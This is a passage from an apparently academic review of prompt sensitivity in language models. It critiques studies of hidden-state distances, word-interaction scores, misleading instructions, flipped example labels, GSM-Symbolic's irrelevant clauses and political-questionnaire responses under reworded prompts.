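Liu and Chu measured these quantities in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, using 500 items from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks and the 12 templates from Zhuo and colleagues. The largest model has 4 billion parameters, and all 11 date from 2024 or earlier. In Llama 3.2 3B on ARC-Challenge, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to keep the bound from rising, and the bound also rose across the layers of all the other models.

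For comparison, they trained an image network, ResNet-101, to sort small pictures into ten classes. The distance between pictures of the same class fell over the first three of its four stages and rose in the last. They conclude that image networks bring equivalent inputs together, while language models push equivalent prompts apart and are sensitive to prompts as a result.

### Problems with the argument from distance

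The distances for the image network and the language models aren't comparable. Liu and Chu scaled the image network's vectors to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. The language models' distances reach about 70, so they must also depend on the lengths of the hidden states. Hidden states usually get longer with depth, because each layer adds to them. Two states with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 0.45 apart if both have length 1 and 67 apart if both have length 150. The distance can therefore grow from near zero to near 70 without any change in direction.

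*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang et al., 2026) reports both measures for the last layer of several larger models. When the format changed, the states of Mixtral-8x7B had a cosine similarity of 0.965 and a distance of 139, compared with 0.770 and 75 for Llama-2-7B. Mixtral's states were much closer in direction than Llama's but almost twice as far apart.

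This problem affects the bound less than it affects the distance. When states get longer, a step of the same size usually changes the output less, so the gradient shrinks as the distance grows and the two effects partly cancel. So length alone may not explain why the bound rises.

But a rising bound doesn't show that sensitivity builds up across the layers. For any pair of prompts, the final log probability changes by the same amount whichever layer the calculation starts from. If the inequality held at every layer, the lowest bound would limit that change, and higher bounds in later layers would be irrelevant. The inequality may fail at some layers, because the Taylor expansion is reliable only for small differences. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors.

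A high bound also doesn't guarantee a large change, as the second edit in the example shows. Such cases are typical in spaces with many dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular. In 3,000 dimensions their cosine is typically about 0.02, so an edit that moved the state in a direction unrelated to the gradient would produce about 2% of the change the bound allows.

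One of Liu and Chu's own results illustrates the gap. When they used a digit instead of an option letter as the token $y$, the bound was higher, but the log probabilities changed much less.

They also found that, within a model family, models with a higher average bound had a higher PromptSensiScore, which measures how often answers switch between right and wrong. This is the most direct link between the bound and behaviour. However, each family has only two or three models, and these also differ in size and accuracy.

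### What moves the hidden state most

Distances are more informative when comparing different edits at the same layer of one model, because the states then have similar lengths. Liu and Chu compared typos, small formatting errors and paraphrases, each at three levels of severity. The formatting errors were doubled or missing spaces, a change of case inside a word, or an extra punctuation mark. GPT-5.4 produced the paraphrases by replacing one, two or three words.

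In most models and datasets, typos moved the states farthest, followed by formatting errors and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu suggest that typos disrupt the usual token splits most, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. The order agrees with Brittlebench, where typos lowered every model's accuracy and paraphrases mostly did little harm. But replacing three words is a mild paraphrase, and a complete rewording could move the states farther.

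Their results for other edits are harder to use because they are partly inconsistent. According to the main text, moving words to new positions shifted the states more than replacing words with synonyms, but the appendix reports the reverse for every model. In both, moving a whole instruction from the end of the prompt to the start had a larger effect than adding one word.

They also measured how much of the variation in logits came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in every model except GPT-2 small and medium. However, a template can shift logits a lot without changing any answer. Suppose the correct option's logit is 10 for one question and 11 for another under one template, and 5 and 6 under a second template. The template then accounts for 96% of the variance. If the second template also lowers the wrong options' logits by 5, the model still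 ranks the options in the same order.

The templates in the study make such shifts likely. Some end with "Answer:", where a letter is a natural continuation, and others end right after the last option, where it isn't. Measuring the difference between the options' logits would show how much the template affects the choice itself.

### Overwriting the hidden state

Liu and Chu also ran one version of a prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with the state from another version, and ran the remaining layers. They then compared the log probability of the correct answer with its log probability in a normal run of the other version. The table gives the average difference for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge.

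| Depth of the overwrite | Difference in log probability |
|---|---|
| No overwrite | 2.49 |
| One quarter of the layers | 1.66 |
| One half | 1.06 |
| Three quarters | 0.73 |

A difference of 2.49 corresponds to a factor of 12 in probability, and 0.73 to a factor of 2. Overwriting reduced the difference in all 11 models, and deeper overwrites reduced it more. Liu and Chu take this as confirmation that distance between states causes prompt sensitivity.

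The experiment's design nearly guarantees this result, though. If the overwrite had covered every token, the remaining layers would have received identical inputs and the difference would have been zero. Some difference remained, so the overwrite probably covered only part of the prompt, such as the last token. Later layers could then still copy information from the original states of earlier tokens. A deeper overwrite leaves fewer layers that can do this.

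The experiment therefore confirms that the differences between prompts reach the output through the hidden states, as they must in a network of this kind. It doesn't show that a model becomes sensitive because it disperses equivalent prompts. The replacement state also carries information about the question and the likely answer, so it isn't clear that the format-related part caused the effect.

Controls can help separate these. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of how networks apply a rule from solved examples, copies the outputs of selected parts of the network from a matched donor prompt into another run. One control uses a donor with the same rule but different random tokens, and the other copies the outputs of randomly chosen parts. The study credits the selected parts only if copying their outputs from the matched donor has a larger effect than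 both controls.

A comparable test for formats could take the average difference between the model's internal states in two formats, calculated from other questions, and add it to the state for a new question. This would supply information about the format but not about the answer. If the model's answers then moved towards those it gives in the other format, that would be good evidence that the format recorded in the state affects its choice.

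### Grouping by wording or by meaning

The distance between the hidden states for two phrasings of a question means little without a comparison, such as the distance between two different questions in the same phrasing. If the two different questions are closer together, the hidden states group prompts by wording more than by meaning. This comparison also avoids the problem of length, as long as all the states come from the same layer.

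*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) fine-tuned three small models, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, by rewarding them for success in two text environments. The fine-tuned models became more sensitive to how a prompt was phrased, which the paper calls prompt overfitting.

The study then added a contrastive term to the training. Such terms generally train a network to give similar states to equivalent inputs and different states to the rest. The models then relied more on the description of their situation and less on the prompt's format, and their performance depended less on phrasing. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had left the states too dependent on wording. Because the training deliberately changed the states, the result is better causal evidence than a correlation, although training also changes much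 else in a network. These small, specialised models are also very different from a current chat model.

### Interactions between words

Qin and colleagues studied sensitivity by measuring how combinations of words in a question affect the answer. They illustrate the idea with the sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green hand" means a beginner, a meaning neither word suggests alone.

To measure such an effect, they replace some of the words with a mask token and score the correct answer by its log odds, $v = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of that answer. Suppose the scores for "beginner" are as follows.

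| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "green" only | 0.2 |
| "hand" only | 0.1 |
| Both | 1.5 |

The interaction effect of the pair is what remains after subtracting the separate effects:

$$I = 1.5 - 0.2 - 0.1 + 0 = 1.2.$$

For a set $S$ of any size, the formula alternately adds and subtracts the scores of all its subsets:

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(x_{S'}).$$

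The effects add up to the original score, which here is 1.5: 0 from the baseline, 0.2 and 0.1 from the single words, and 1.2 from the pair. Qin and colleagues also extract effects that occur when any one of several words is present, such as "terrible" or "awful" in a bad review.

This method can separate a change in processing from a fixed preference for one label. If a format raised all four scores by 1, the interaction would be $2.5 - 1.2 - 1.1 + 1$, which is still 1.2, so a fixed increase in the correct label's score cancels out. If the interactions change, the format has changed how the score depends on the words of the question.

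The researchers applied the method to 50 open models, using ARC, MMLU and five templates. The templates differ only in details such as "Answers" or "ANSWERS", one colon or two, and "A." or "A)". The researchers counted an effect as stable if it kept its sign and neither doubled nor halved. When the model's answer changed between two templates, about half of the larger effects changed sign, and only 3% to 7% were stable. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the larger effects were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

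Different effects can add up to similar scores, just as $1 + 1$ and $3 - 1$ both make 2, so a lot can change inside the model while its answer stays the same. Qin and colleagues regard this as hidden instability that tests of the output miss. A user would notice it only if the answers to such items were more likely to change in some other format. Qin and colleagues don't test this item by item, but models with less stable interactions tended to give less consistent answers overall.

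### How much the interaction scores can show

With $n$ words there are $2^n$ masked versions, and the formula turns their $2^n$ scores into $2^n$ effects. The effects would match the scores exactly even if the scores were random numbers, so the match doesn't prove that the network combines words in this way. The largest 3% to 5% of the effects came close to reproducing all the scores. This is better evidence, but it is partly due to the method, which looks for the decomposition with the smallest total effect.

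Masking is a greater concern. A question with nine words and four one-word options has 8,192 masked versions, and most of them are missing several words. Language models that predict the next token don't normally see such text in training. Qin and colleagues argue that their mask tokens avoid artificial signals, but the tokens include markers for unknown words, padding and the end of a text. An end-of-text marker in the middle of a question may well have its own effect on a model. So the interactions could partly reflect how the format changes the model's response to damaged text, which ordinary users never send.

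The mask token also differs between models, sometimes within one family. Qwen3 8B and 14B use a padding token meant for images, while the other Qwen3 sizes use an end-of-text token. Repeating the measurements with a second mask token would show how much this choice affects the results.

The sensitivity score has a problem of its own. For effects $a$ and $b$ of the same set of words in two templates, it uses the relative change:

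$$\frac{|a-b|}{(|a|+|b|)/2}.$$

In one of the study's examples, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" goes from 0.6242 to 0.6076, a relative change of 0.03. The effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" goes from 0.5175 to −0.0594, a relative change of 2. This is the maximum, and any change of sign produces it, however small the effects, so a change from 0.11 to −0.01 scores the same as one from 1 to −1.

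The model scores, which average these changes, ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. For comparison, suppose the effects in two templates were unrelated, with random signs and with sizes drawn from an exponential distribution. Half the pairs would have opposite signs and score 2, and the rest would average 1, for an overall score of 1.5. Of the 50 models, 38 scored above that.

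Real effects needn't follow this distribution, so the comparison is rough. Still, doubling a colon rarely changes most of a model's answers, so it is unlikely to replace nearly all of the processing behind them. Part of the measured instability probably comes from the masks and from small effects that the relative measure exaggerates. The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. It hardly changed when Qin and colleagues varied the threshold for including effects, with an average rank correlation of 0.99.

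### Four factors linked to lower sensitivity

Qin and colleagues found lower scores for instruction-tuned models, larger models, dense models and prompts with solved examples. Dense models use all their parameters for every token, unlike mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only some parts of the network. The table gives ARC scores for the three model factors, with an exception to each.

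| Factor | Example | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3 8B: 1.66 before, 1.47 after | OLMoE: 1.71 before, 1.72 after |
| Size | Qwen2.5: 1.68 at 0.5 billion parameters, 1.27 at 72 billion | OLMo 2: 1.63 at 7 billion, 1.62 at 32 billion |
| Dense architecture | Qwen3 4B: 1.48; mixture-of-experts Qwen3 30B: 1.58 | Mistral 7B: 1.75; mixture-of-experts Mixtral: 1.70 |

Comparisons between dense and mixture-of-experts models have to account for the number of parameters each uses per token. The Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model uses 3 billion, so the 4-billion dense model is a fairly close match. Mixtral uses 13 billion to Mistral's 7 billion, and Qin and colleagues cite this difference to explain why that pair is an exception. In their four matched comparisons, the dense model scored lower each time. They suggest that a change of format may send tokens to different experts.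 Testing this would require recording which experts each format activates.

Most of the improvement came with the first solved example. But the prompts with examples also opened with an instruction to choose the best answer and give only its letter. The basic templates lack this instruction, so it may explain part of the improvement. Earlier work on underspecified prompts found that stating the task and the permitted labels reduced variation even without examples.

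These findings are consistent with those of Sclar and colleagues, who still found large spreads in bigger and instruction-tuned models, because a factor can reduce sensitivity without removing it. Qin and colleagues also repeated their analysis with paraphrased and reordered instructions for open-ended requests, mainly on Llama 2 models, and found the same four factors.

The hidden-state distances don't show the same pattern. In Qwen3 8B, the instruction-tuned version had the lower interaction score, but its states moved farther between formats than the base model's, by both cosine similarity and distance. Across the 15 pairs that Qin and colleagues compared, neither measure showed consistently more movement in one version than in the other. This is further evidence against measuring sensitivity by distance alone.

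Qin and colleagues propose a common mechanism for the four factors. They call an interaction low-order if it involves up to a third of the input words and high-order if it involves more than two thirds. High-order interactions were the least stable. All four factors mainly stabilised the low-order ones, which were already the most stable, and did little for the high-order ones.

Some of this pattern may come from the arithmetic. An interaction between two words combines four scores, while one between ten words combines 1,024. If a format change shifted each score by a small independent random amount, the ten-word interaction would typically shift 16 times as much as the two-word one. High-order effects would then look unstable, and be harder for any factor to stabilise, even if the network handled complex combinations no worse than simple ones.

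### Tracing an effect to particular parts

More direct evidence would come from changing one part of the network and checking whether the format's effect disappears. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) does this for a related problem, in which the model follows a cue in the prompt that suggests an answer. It tests attention heads, the units within a layer that copy information from one token to another. The test replaces a single head's output at the answer position with its output from a run without the cue. If the model returns to the answer it gave without the cue, that head helped carry the cue's influence.

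In several model families, a small set of heads in the middle and late layers had this effect. Some, which the study calls readers, attend mainly to the letter the cue suggests. Others, called writers, affect the answer even though they attend mostly elsewhere. Base models also have heads that attend strongly to the suggested letter, but the study didn't replace single heads in those models, so the evidence there is only descriptive.

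Unlike a cue that suggests an answer, a colon or a space has no content, and its influence may be spread over many more heads. The same method could test this by copying head outputs from a run with one separator into a run with another, for example using the two task280 formats that gave LLaMA-2-7B such different scores. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that results of this kind depend on which prompts researchers compare, how much of the network they replace and how they measure the outcome. Two formats that end in the same token would make the cleanest comparison, because any difference at the answer position would then have to come from earlier in the prompt.

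## Whether models respond to the meaning of the task

Changing the separator in a prompt can change a model's answer even when the model makes good use of the question. Researchers therefore need to test how much a model depends on form separately from how much it depends on meaning.

### The form test and the meaning test

A system that works from the meaning of a task should pass two tests. Its answer should stay the same when only the prompt's form changes (the form test, which measures invariance), and should change to match when the prompt asks for something else (the meaning test, which measures sensitivity).

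A program that answers D to everything passes only the form test. A model can also respond to meaning but fail the form test. Suppose a model classifies film reviews, and its log odds for "positive" are a number that depends on the review plus a number that depends on the format. The second number is 0 for the first format and 2 for the second format.

| Review | Number from the review | Chance of "positive", first format | Chance of "positive", second format |
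|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 4 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Mildly favourable | 1 | 73% | 95% |
| Mildly unfavourable | −1 | 27% | 73% |
| Hostile | −4 | 2% | 12% |

The model fails the form test on the mildly unfavourable review because its most probable answer depends on the format. But in both formats, replacing an enthusiastic review with a hostile one changes the answer. A format effect therefore shows that something besides meaning affects the answer, but it does not show how much meaning affects it.

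Scoring well above chance is a weak test of whether a model responds to the meaning of a task, because it shows only that the model's answers depend on the items in some way. A stricter test keeps the items the same and changes the task description, either in the instruction or in the labels of the solved examples.

### Misleading instructions

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) changed the instruction for natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one text follows from another. For instance, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" doesn't follow from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet."

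They wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds:

- Instructive templates ask the right question, such as "Are we justified in saying that…?"
- Moderately misleading templates ask for a related task, such as whether the second text paraphrases the first.
- Extremely misleading templates ask for an unrelated one, such as whether the first text is sports news.
- Irrelevant templates put a stray sentence between the texts, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes.
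- Null templates contain only the two texts.

The models ranged from ALBERT (235 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion) and included T0, an early family of instruction-tuned models. The tests covered 11 pairings of a model with a particular number of solved examples. Instructive templates did significantly better than irrelevant ones in only two of the 11, better than at least one kind of misleading template in eight, and better than null templates in ten. The paper is therefore weaker evidence that models ignored misleading instructions than that they didn't need relevant ones.

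Most of these combinations included solved examples, which weakens the test because a model could work out the task from them and had little need for the instruction. GPT-3 saw its examples in the prompt, while the other models received further training on theirs.

Without examples, most models scored close to chance, so only the T0 models are informative. T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other kind. Yet it scored 78% when the template asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the instructive templates. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered that question correctly would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

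Webson and Pavlick also changed the answer words. With 32 training examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's median accuracy by 22.2 points, far more than changing the kind of template did. T0 learned faster from a misleading template with "yes" and "no" as the answers than from a good template with "cat" and "dog". The models were thus sensitive to the meaning of the answer words, even where the meaning of the instruction had little effect.

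These comparisons assume that people would do badly with a useless instruction. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person saw one test item before any others, so that they couldn't learn the task from earlier items. For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose texts for which the requested task and the inference task had opposite answers. For example, people had to judge whether two sentences about rabbits shared many words. The sentences did, but the second didn't follow from the first.

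People followed the misleading instructions, but with irrelevant ones they fell back on the inference task, much as the models did. When the only "instruction" was a complaint about Middle English inflections, people got 79% right, compared with 83% for both T0++ and Flan-T5, 75% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. A high score with an irrelevant instruction therefore doesn't show that a model lacks understanding, since people also infer a default task when they see two texts followed by a choice of yes or no.

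The difference remained for misleading instructions. T0++ and Flan-T5 mostly did the inference task regardless of the instruction, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 was closer to the human pattern but varied a lot between instructions. When the instruction was to judge whether the two texts had the same meaning, people followed it, while GPT-4 gave the inference answer on all five items. This was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the newest model in either study, so the results don't show how often current models make this mistake.

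### Wrong labels in the examples

A prompt can describe a task through solved examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, kept the example texts and replaced their correct labels with random ones. They used six language models, each scored in two ways, and 26 datasets, with 16 examples per prompt. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

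Random labels are a mild change, though. If a task has two labels, about eight of 16 random ones will be correct. A person who saw such a list might conclude that someone had labelled it carelessly and still answer correctly, so an unchanged answer isn't clearly a failure.

In a harder test, every label was wrong. The examples still worked better than no examples, but the results varied. MetaICL, a small model trained specifically to learn from examples, kept 92% of their benefit in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification.

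Other properties of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the ordinary scoring method. Min and colleagues conclude that examples help mainly by showing what the texts look like, which labels are available and the format that combines them. This agrees with the idea that a model uses a prompt to identify a familiar kind of document, and it explains how a model could do a task well while barely using the labels that define it.

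In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues flipped the labels in the examples, so that every good review was "negative" and every bad one "positive". The examples then defined a clear rule that contradicted the ordinary meaning of the words. Each prompt had 16 examples per label. They still counted the ordinary label as correct, so a model that followed the flipped rule would score below 50%.

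Small models hardly changed their answers. GPT-3 fell to about chance but no further. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had followed the flipped rule perfectly, its 90.3% would have become 9.7%. Suppose instead that it followed the rule on a random share $w$ of the items. Then

$$90.3(1-w) + 9.7w = 22.5,$$

which gives $w \approx 0.84$. The model evidently used the labels, and their meaning in the prompt mostly outweighed their ordinary meaning.

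The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because GPT-3, the largest model that Min and colleagues tested, didn't follow flipped labels either. Their finding may hold for the models of the time but not in general.

With "foo" and "bar" as labels, which have no useful ordinary meaning, the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM did better than its base model, PaLM, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. But with flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Wei and colleagues take this to mean that instruction tuning strengthens models' use of both the examples and the ordinary meaning of labels, but strengthens their use of ordinary meaning more.

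The flipped-label test measures whether a model follows a word's ordinary meaning or the meaning the prompt's examples give it, and it isn't obvious which is better. A model that calls a good review "positive" rather than "negative", despite 32 examples with flipped labels, is responding to the word's ordinary meaning. A model can therefore fail to follow the flip without relying on superficial features.

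*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a more recent version of the experiment, compares each small model's answers without examples to its answers with examples whose labels are correct or inverted. For tasks with three labels, it rotates them, so that "entailment" becomes "neutral", "neutral" becomes "contradiction" and "contradiction" becomes "entailment". It concludes that small models cannot flip their labels. The large models in the 2023 study came out before today's reasoning models, so neither study shows how reasoning models would treat a flipped rule.

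### Irrelevant clauses in mathematics problems

Adding an irrelevant fact to a question changes more than its form, because the new words have a meaning and a reader may reasonably wonder why they are there. The task and the correct answer stay the same.

The best-known experiment of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The 25 models tested were given eight solved examples and then wrote out their reasoning. Changing only the names, which is close to a form test, had a modest effect. Changing the numbers, which alters the correct answer but not the steps, lowered scores more.

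They then added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Every model did worse with the added clauses. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65 points, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Most of the drop remained when the eight examples were other versions of the same question, each with the correct steps and no irrelevant clause. Examples that contained irrelevant clauses didn't help the two models tested with them.

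Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models match a question to solutions in their training data instead of reasoning about it. A model might turn "smaller" into a subtraction because similar training problems needed one. The claim attracted a lot of attention, and criticism of it concerns either the changed numbers or the added clauses.

Some variation in scores between the 50 sets of questions with changed numbers is inevitable. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) point out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that a model with a fixed chance of success will still score differently on different sets of 100 questions. For a model that gets about 75% right, the standard error is 4.3 points, so the highest score on 50 independent sets should be almost 20 points above the lowest. Llama 3 8B's scores spanned only about 12 points, probably because every set used the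 same 100 templates, so no set was much harder than another.

They also argue that the new numbers made the questions harder. In the template that the Apple paper prints as its example, the total number of toys was originally 62, but the new versions use a total between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues used a separate addition test to estimate how often Phi-3.5-mini would do all the arithmetic correctly. They estimated 82.1% with the new range of numbers and 86.6% with a range closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's actual drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points, and the estimates for both models are based on a single template.

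Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the open models again. They used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct})}{1 - P(\text{correct})} = a_t + \beta V + \delta\gamma.$$

Here $a_t$ depends on the template, and $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original. The term $\gamma$ measures the size of the numbers by adding up their base-10 logarithms. For the kiwi question, it would be $\log 44 + \log 58 \approx 3.4$, since the measure ignores numbers written as words. (The full analysis centres $\gamma$ on its average.)

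Without the $\gamma$ term, the difference between original and new versions was statistically significant for only eight of the 20 models. The new questions contained larger numbers, and after adjusting for this, the difference was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the difference was not significant with any of four other prompt formats. So a result that many people took as evidence about reasoning also depended on the prompt template.

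However, a non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no effect, because a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected with only 100 original questions. For 21 of the 25 models in the Apple study, the original score was above the centre of the scores on new versions. That consistency suggests a real difference, but all the models answered the same 100 originals, so a slightly easy set would have raised all the original scores.

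Długosz and colleagues didn't study added clauses. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, tested them on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with added clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. On all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study.

GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. It accepted a clause about Luis taking three unpaid days off in February, in a question about a later total. It rejected one in which three of Qasim's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which plausibly changes his score. On the 117 questions that remained, the models lost 0 to 2 points, and none of these losses was distinguishable from zero.

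GPT-4o was in both studies, and its drop also disappeared after the filtering, so the improvement can't be due only to newer models. Much of the original effect may have come from clauses that a sensible reader could take into account, as Grice's theory of conversation would predict.

The filtering relied on a model to decide which clauses were ambiguous. If that model was prone to the same mistakes as the models being tested, it would have removed exactly the clauses that mislead them. A second model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop in accuracy was still negligible. But with 117 questions and an accuracy of around 95%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a real loss of 3 or 4 points could have gone unnoticed.

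The kiwi question also seems less ambiguous than the one about Qasim's baskets, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. Giving the questions to people would be a better way to decide which clauses are misleading, and would show whether people make the same subtraction. Testing people also changed the interpretation of irrelevant instructions.

### Three interpretations

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these results. The table gives what each interpretation predicts.

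| Interpretation | Form test | Meaning test |
|---|---|---|
| Models use surface cues in place of the task | Fails when an edit disturbs a cue | Fails when the cues stay the same but the meaning changes |
| Models represent the task but express it unreliably | Fails, but less so with better scoring or fewer distractions | Passes once the obstacle is gone |
| Models combine several sources of information | Fails mostly on close decisions | Depends on which source is stronger |

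Mirzadeh and colleagues hold that models rely on surface cues in mathematical reasoning. Their account resembles shortcut learning, in which a rule works only on familiar data. Webson and Pavlick argue more cautiously that success with misleading instructions casts doubt on whether models understand instructions as people do, which allows for some other kind of understanding. T0++'s 78% on the grammar question is the best evidence here that models rely on surface cues.

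The results with flipped labels are evidence against a strong version of the view that models respond to surface cues rather than meaning. The prompts given to text-davinci-002 kept the same texts, layout and two label words. Only the pairing of texts with labels changed, and most of the model's answers changed accordingly. A surface-cue explanation would have to count the relation between a review's opinion and its label as a cue, which leaves little difference between cues and meaning. The small losses on the filtered mathematics questions are also evidence against the view for newer models, at least on school arithmetic.

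**Competence and performance.** The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it, which tiredness, distraction and limited memory can impair. A slip of the tongue is a failure of performance and is weak evidence about the speaker's competence.

Ivanova and colleagues make a similar distinction for mathematics. They argue that turning a story into a series of operations takes reasoning, while carrying out the operations is more mechanical, so a model can reason correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. Hua and colleagues' finding that judged accuracy was stable across templates also fits this view, as does the large gain from contextual calibration.

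Długosz and colleagues had models write a Python function so that a computer could do the arithmetic. For Phi-2, the performance drop on new versions of the problems remained significant with two different plain-language prompts but not with either code prompt, as we would expect if arithmetic was the obstacle. But for five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant even when the prompt was just reworded, which arithmetic alone can't explain.

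The results with misleading instructions are harder to explain as a failure of performance. T0++ was good at natural language inference, but it did this task even when the prompt asked for a different one. Webson and Pavlick argue against the possibility that the models understood their instructions but ignored them altogether, because such models would do equally well with every kind of template, and these did not. They grant that a model might partly ignore its instructions, for instance by using whichever features are easiest.

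The distinction between competence and performance can be used to excuse any failure, since anyone can claim that the model knew the answer but didn't show it. The distinction is informative only if it identifies an obstacle in advance and predicts that removing it will restore the correct answer, as with calibration and code prompts.

**A combination of sources.** Wei and colleagues hold that models use both the ordinary meaning of labels and the pairing shown in the examples, and that size and training change the balance. Adding the format gives a simple formula for the log odds of a label:

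$$\ell = w_m\, m(x) + w_e\, e(x) + b.$$

The term $m(x)$ is the support from the label's ordinary meaning, $e(x)$ is the support from the examples, and $b$ is the effect of the format. With correct labels, $m$ and $e$ have the same sign, and $b$ determines the answer only in close cases, such as the mildly unfavourable review. With flipped labels, $m$ and $e$ have opposite signs, so the answer depends on the weights. A small model has a low $w_e$ and keeps its answer, while text-davinci-002 has a higher $w_e$ and usually changes its answer.

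This interpretation fits most of the evidence, partly because its two weights can be adjusted after the fact to fit almost any score. The link to size is also weaker than the summary suggests. GPT-J, one of the smaller models, lost nearly 10 points when all the labels were wrong, and Flan-PaLM followed flipped labels less than PaLM of the same size.

If close decisions cause most failures on the form test, models should be more sensitive where they are less accurate. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych found this pattern in older models, with a correlation of −0.88 between accuracy and sensitivity across models and prompts. But their edits could change the meaning of an item, so their results mix the two tests. The pattern also has exceptions, which makes accuracy a poor proxy for how close a decision was. On HumanEval, for example, Llama 3 70B was less sensitive than GPT-4o because it consistently failed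 the hard problems.

The formula also implies that changing the separator should alter more answers when labels are flipped than when they are correct. Flipped labels make the two sources of meaning conflict, which should leave more decisions close, especially in models that end up near chance. A researcher could test this prediction by running the same set of formats on a current model, once with correct labels and once with flipped ones.

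## Opinions and personality scores under changed wording, in models and people

When a model's answer to a benchmark question changes with the wording, at least one of the answers is wrong. Questions about opinions, values and personality have no correct answer. If a model agrees with a statement in one wording and disagrees with it in another, it is unclear which answer a researcher should report as the model's view, or whether the model has one.

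### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from four options, ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Their answers determine their position on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models. Ten of the papers used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

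Röttger and colleagues first left that instruction out. They tested ten models from 2023, and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers for 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 emphasised that the model couldn't express an opinion and 63 argued both sides, but only six were refusals.

Adding pressure helped get an answer from only some models. When the prompt claimed that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose an option, Mistral 7B always chose one and GPT-3.5 nearly always did, while GPT-4 almost never did. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions to choose but stopped complying when the prompt included this threat.

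They then prompted Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 for opinions using ten slightly different wordings. The table shows the two wordings whose scores differed most for each model. Negative scores mean left and libertarian.

| Model | Opening question | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | asks for its "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | asks how it "perceives" the statement | −6.0 | −3.5 |
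| GPT-3.5 | asks how it "perceives" the statement | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | tells it to "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Each gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for the 2020 election. But both models stayed in the libertarian left quarter with all ten wordings, so the wording changed their exact position but not their general direction. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper that uses the same test, defends it on similar grounds, citing evidence that models lean in the same political direction across different questionnaires.

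Mistral agreed with some wordings and disagreed with others for 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 did so for 23. These counts cover all the wordings, so a single rewording would change fewer answers.

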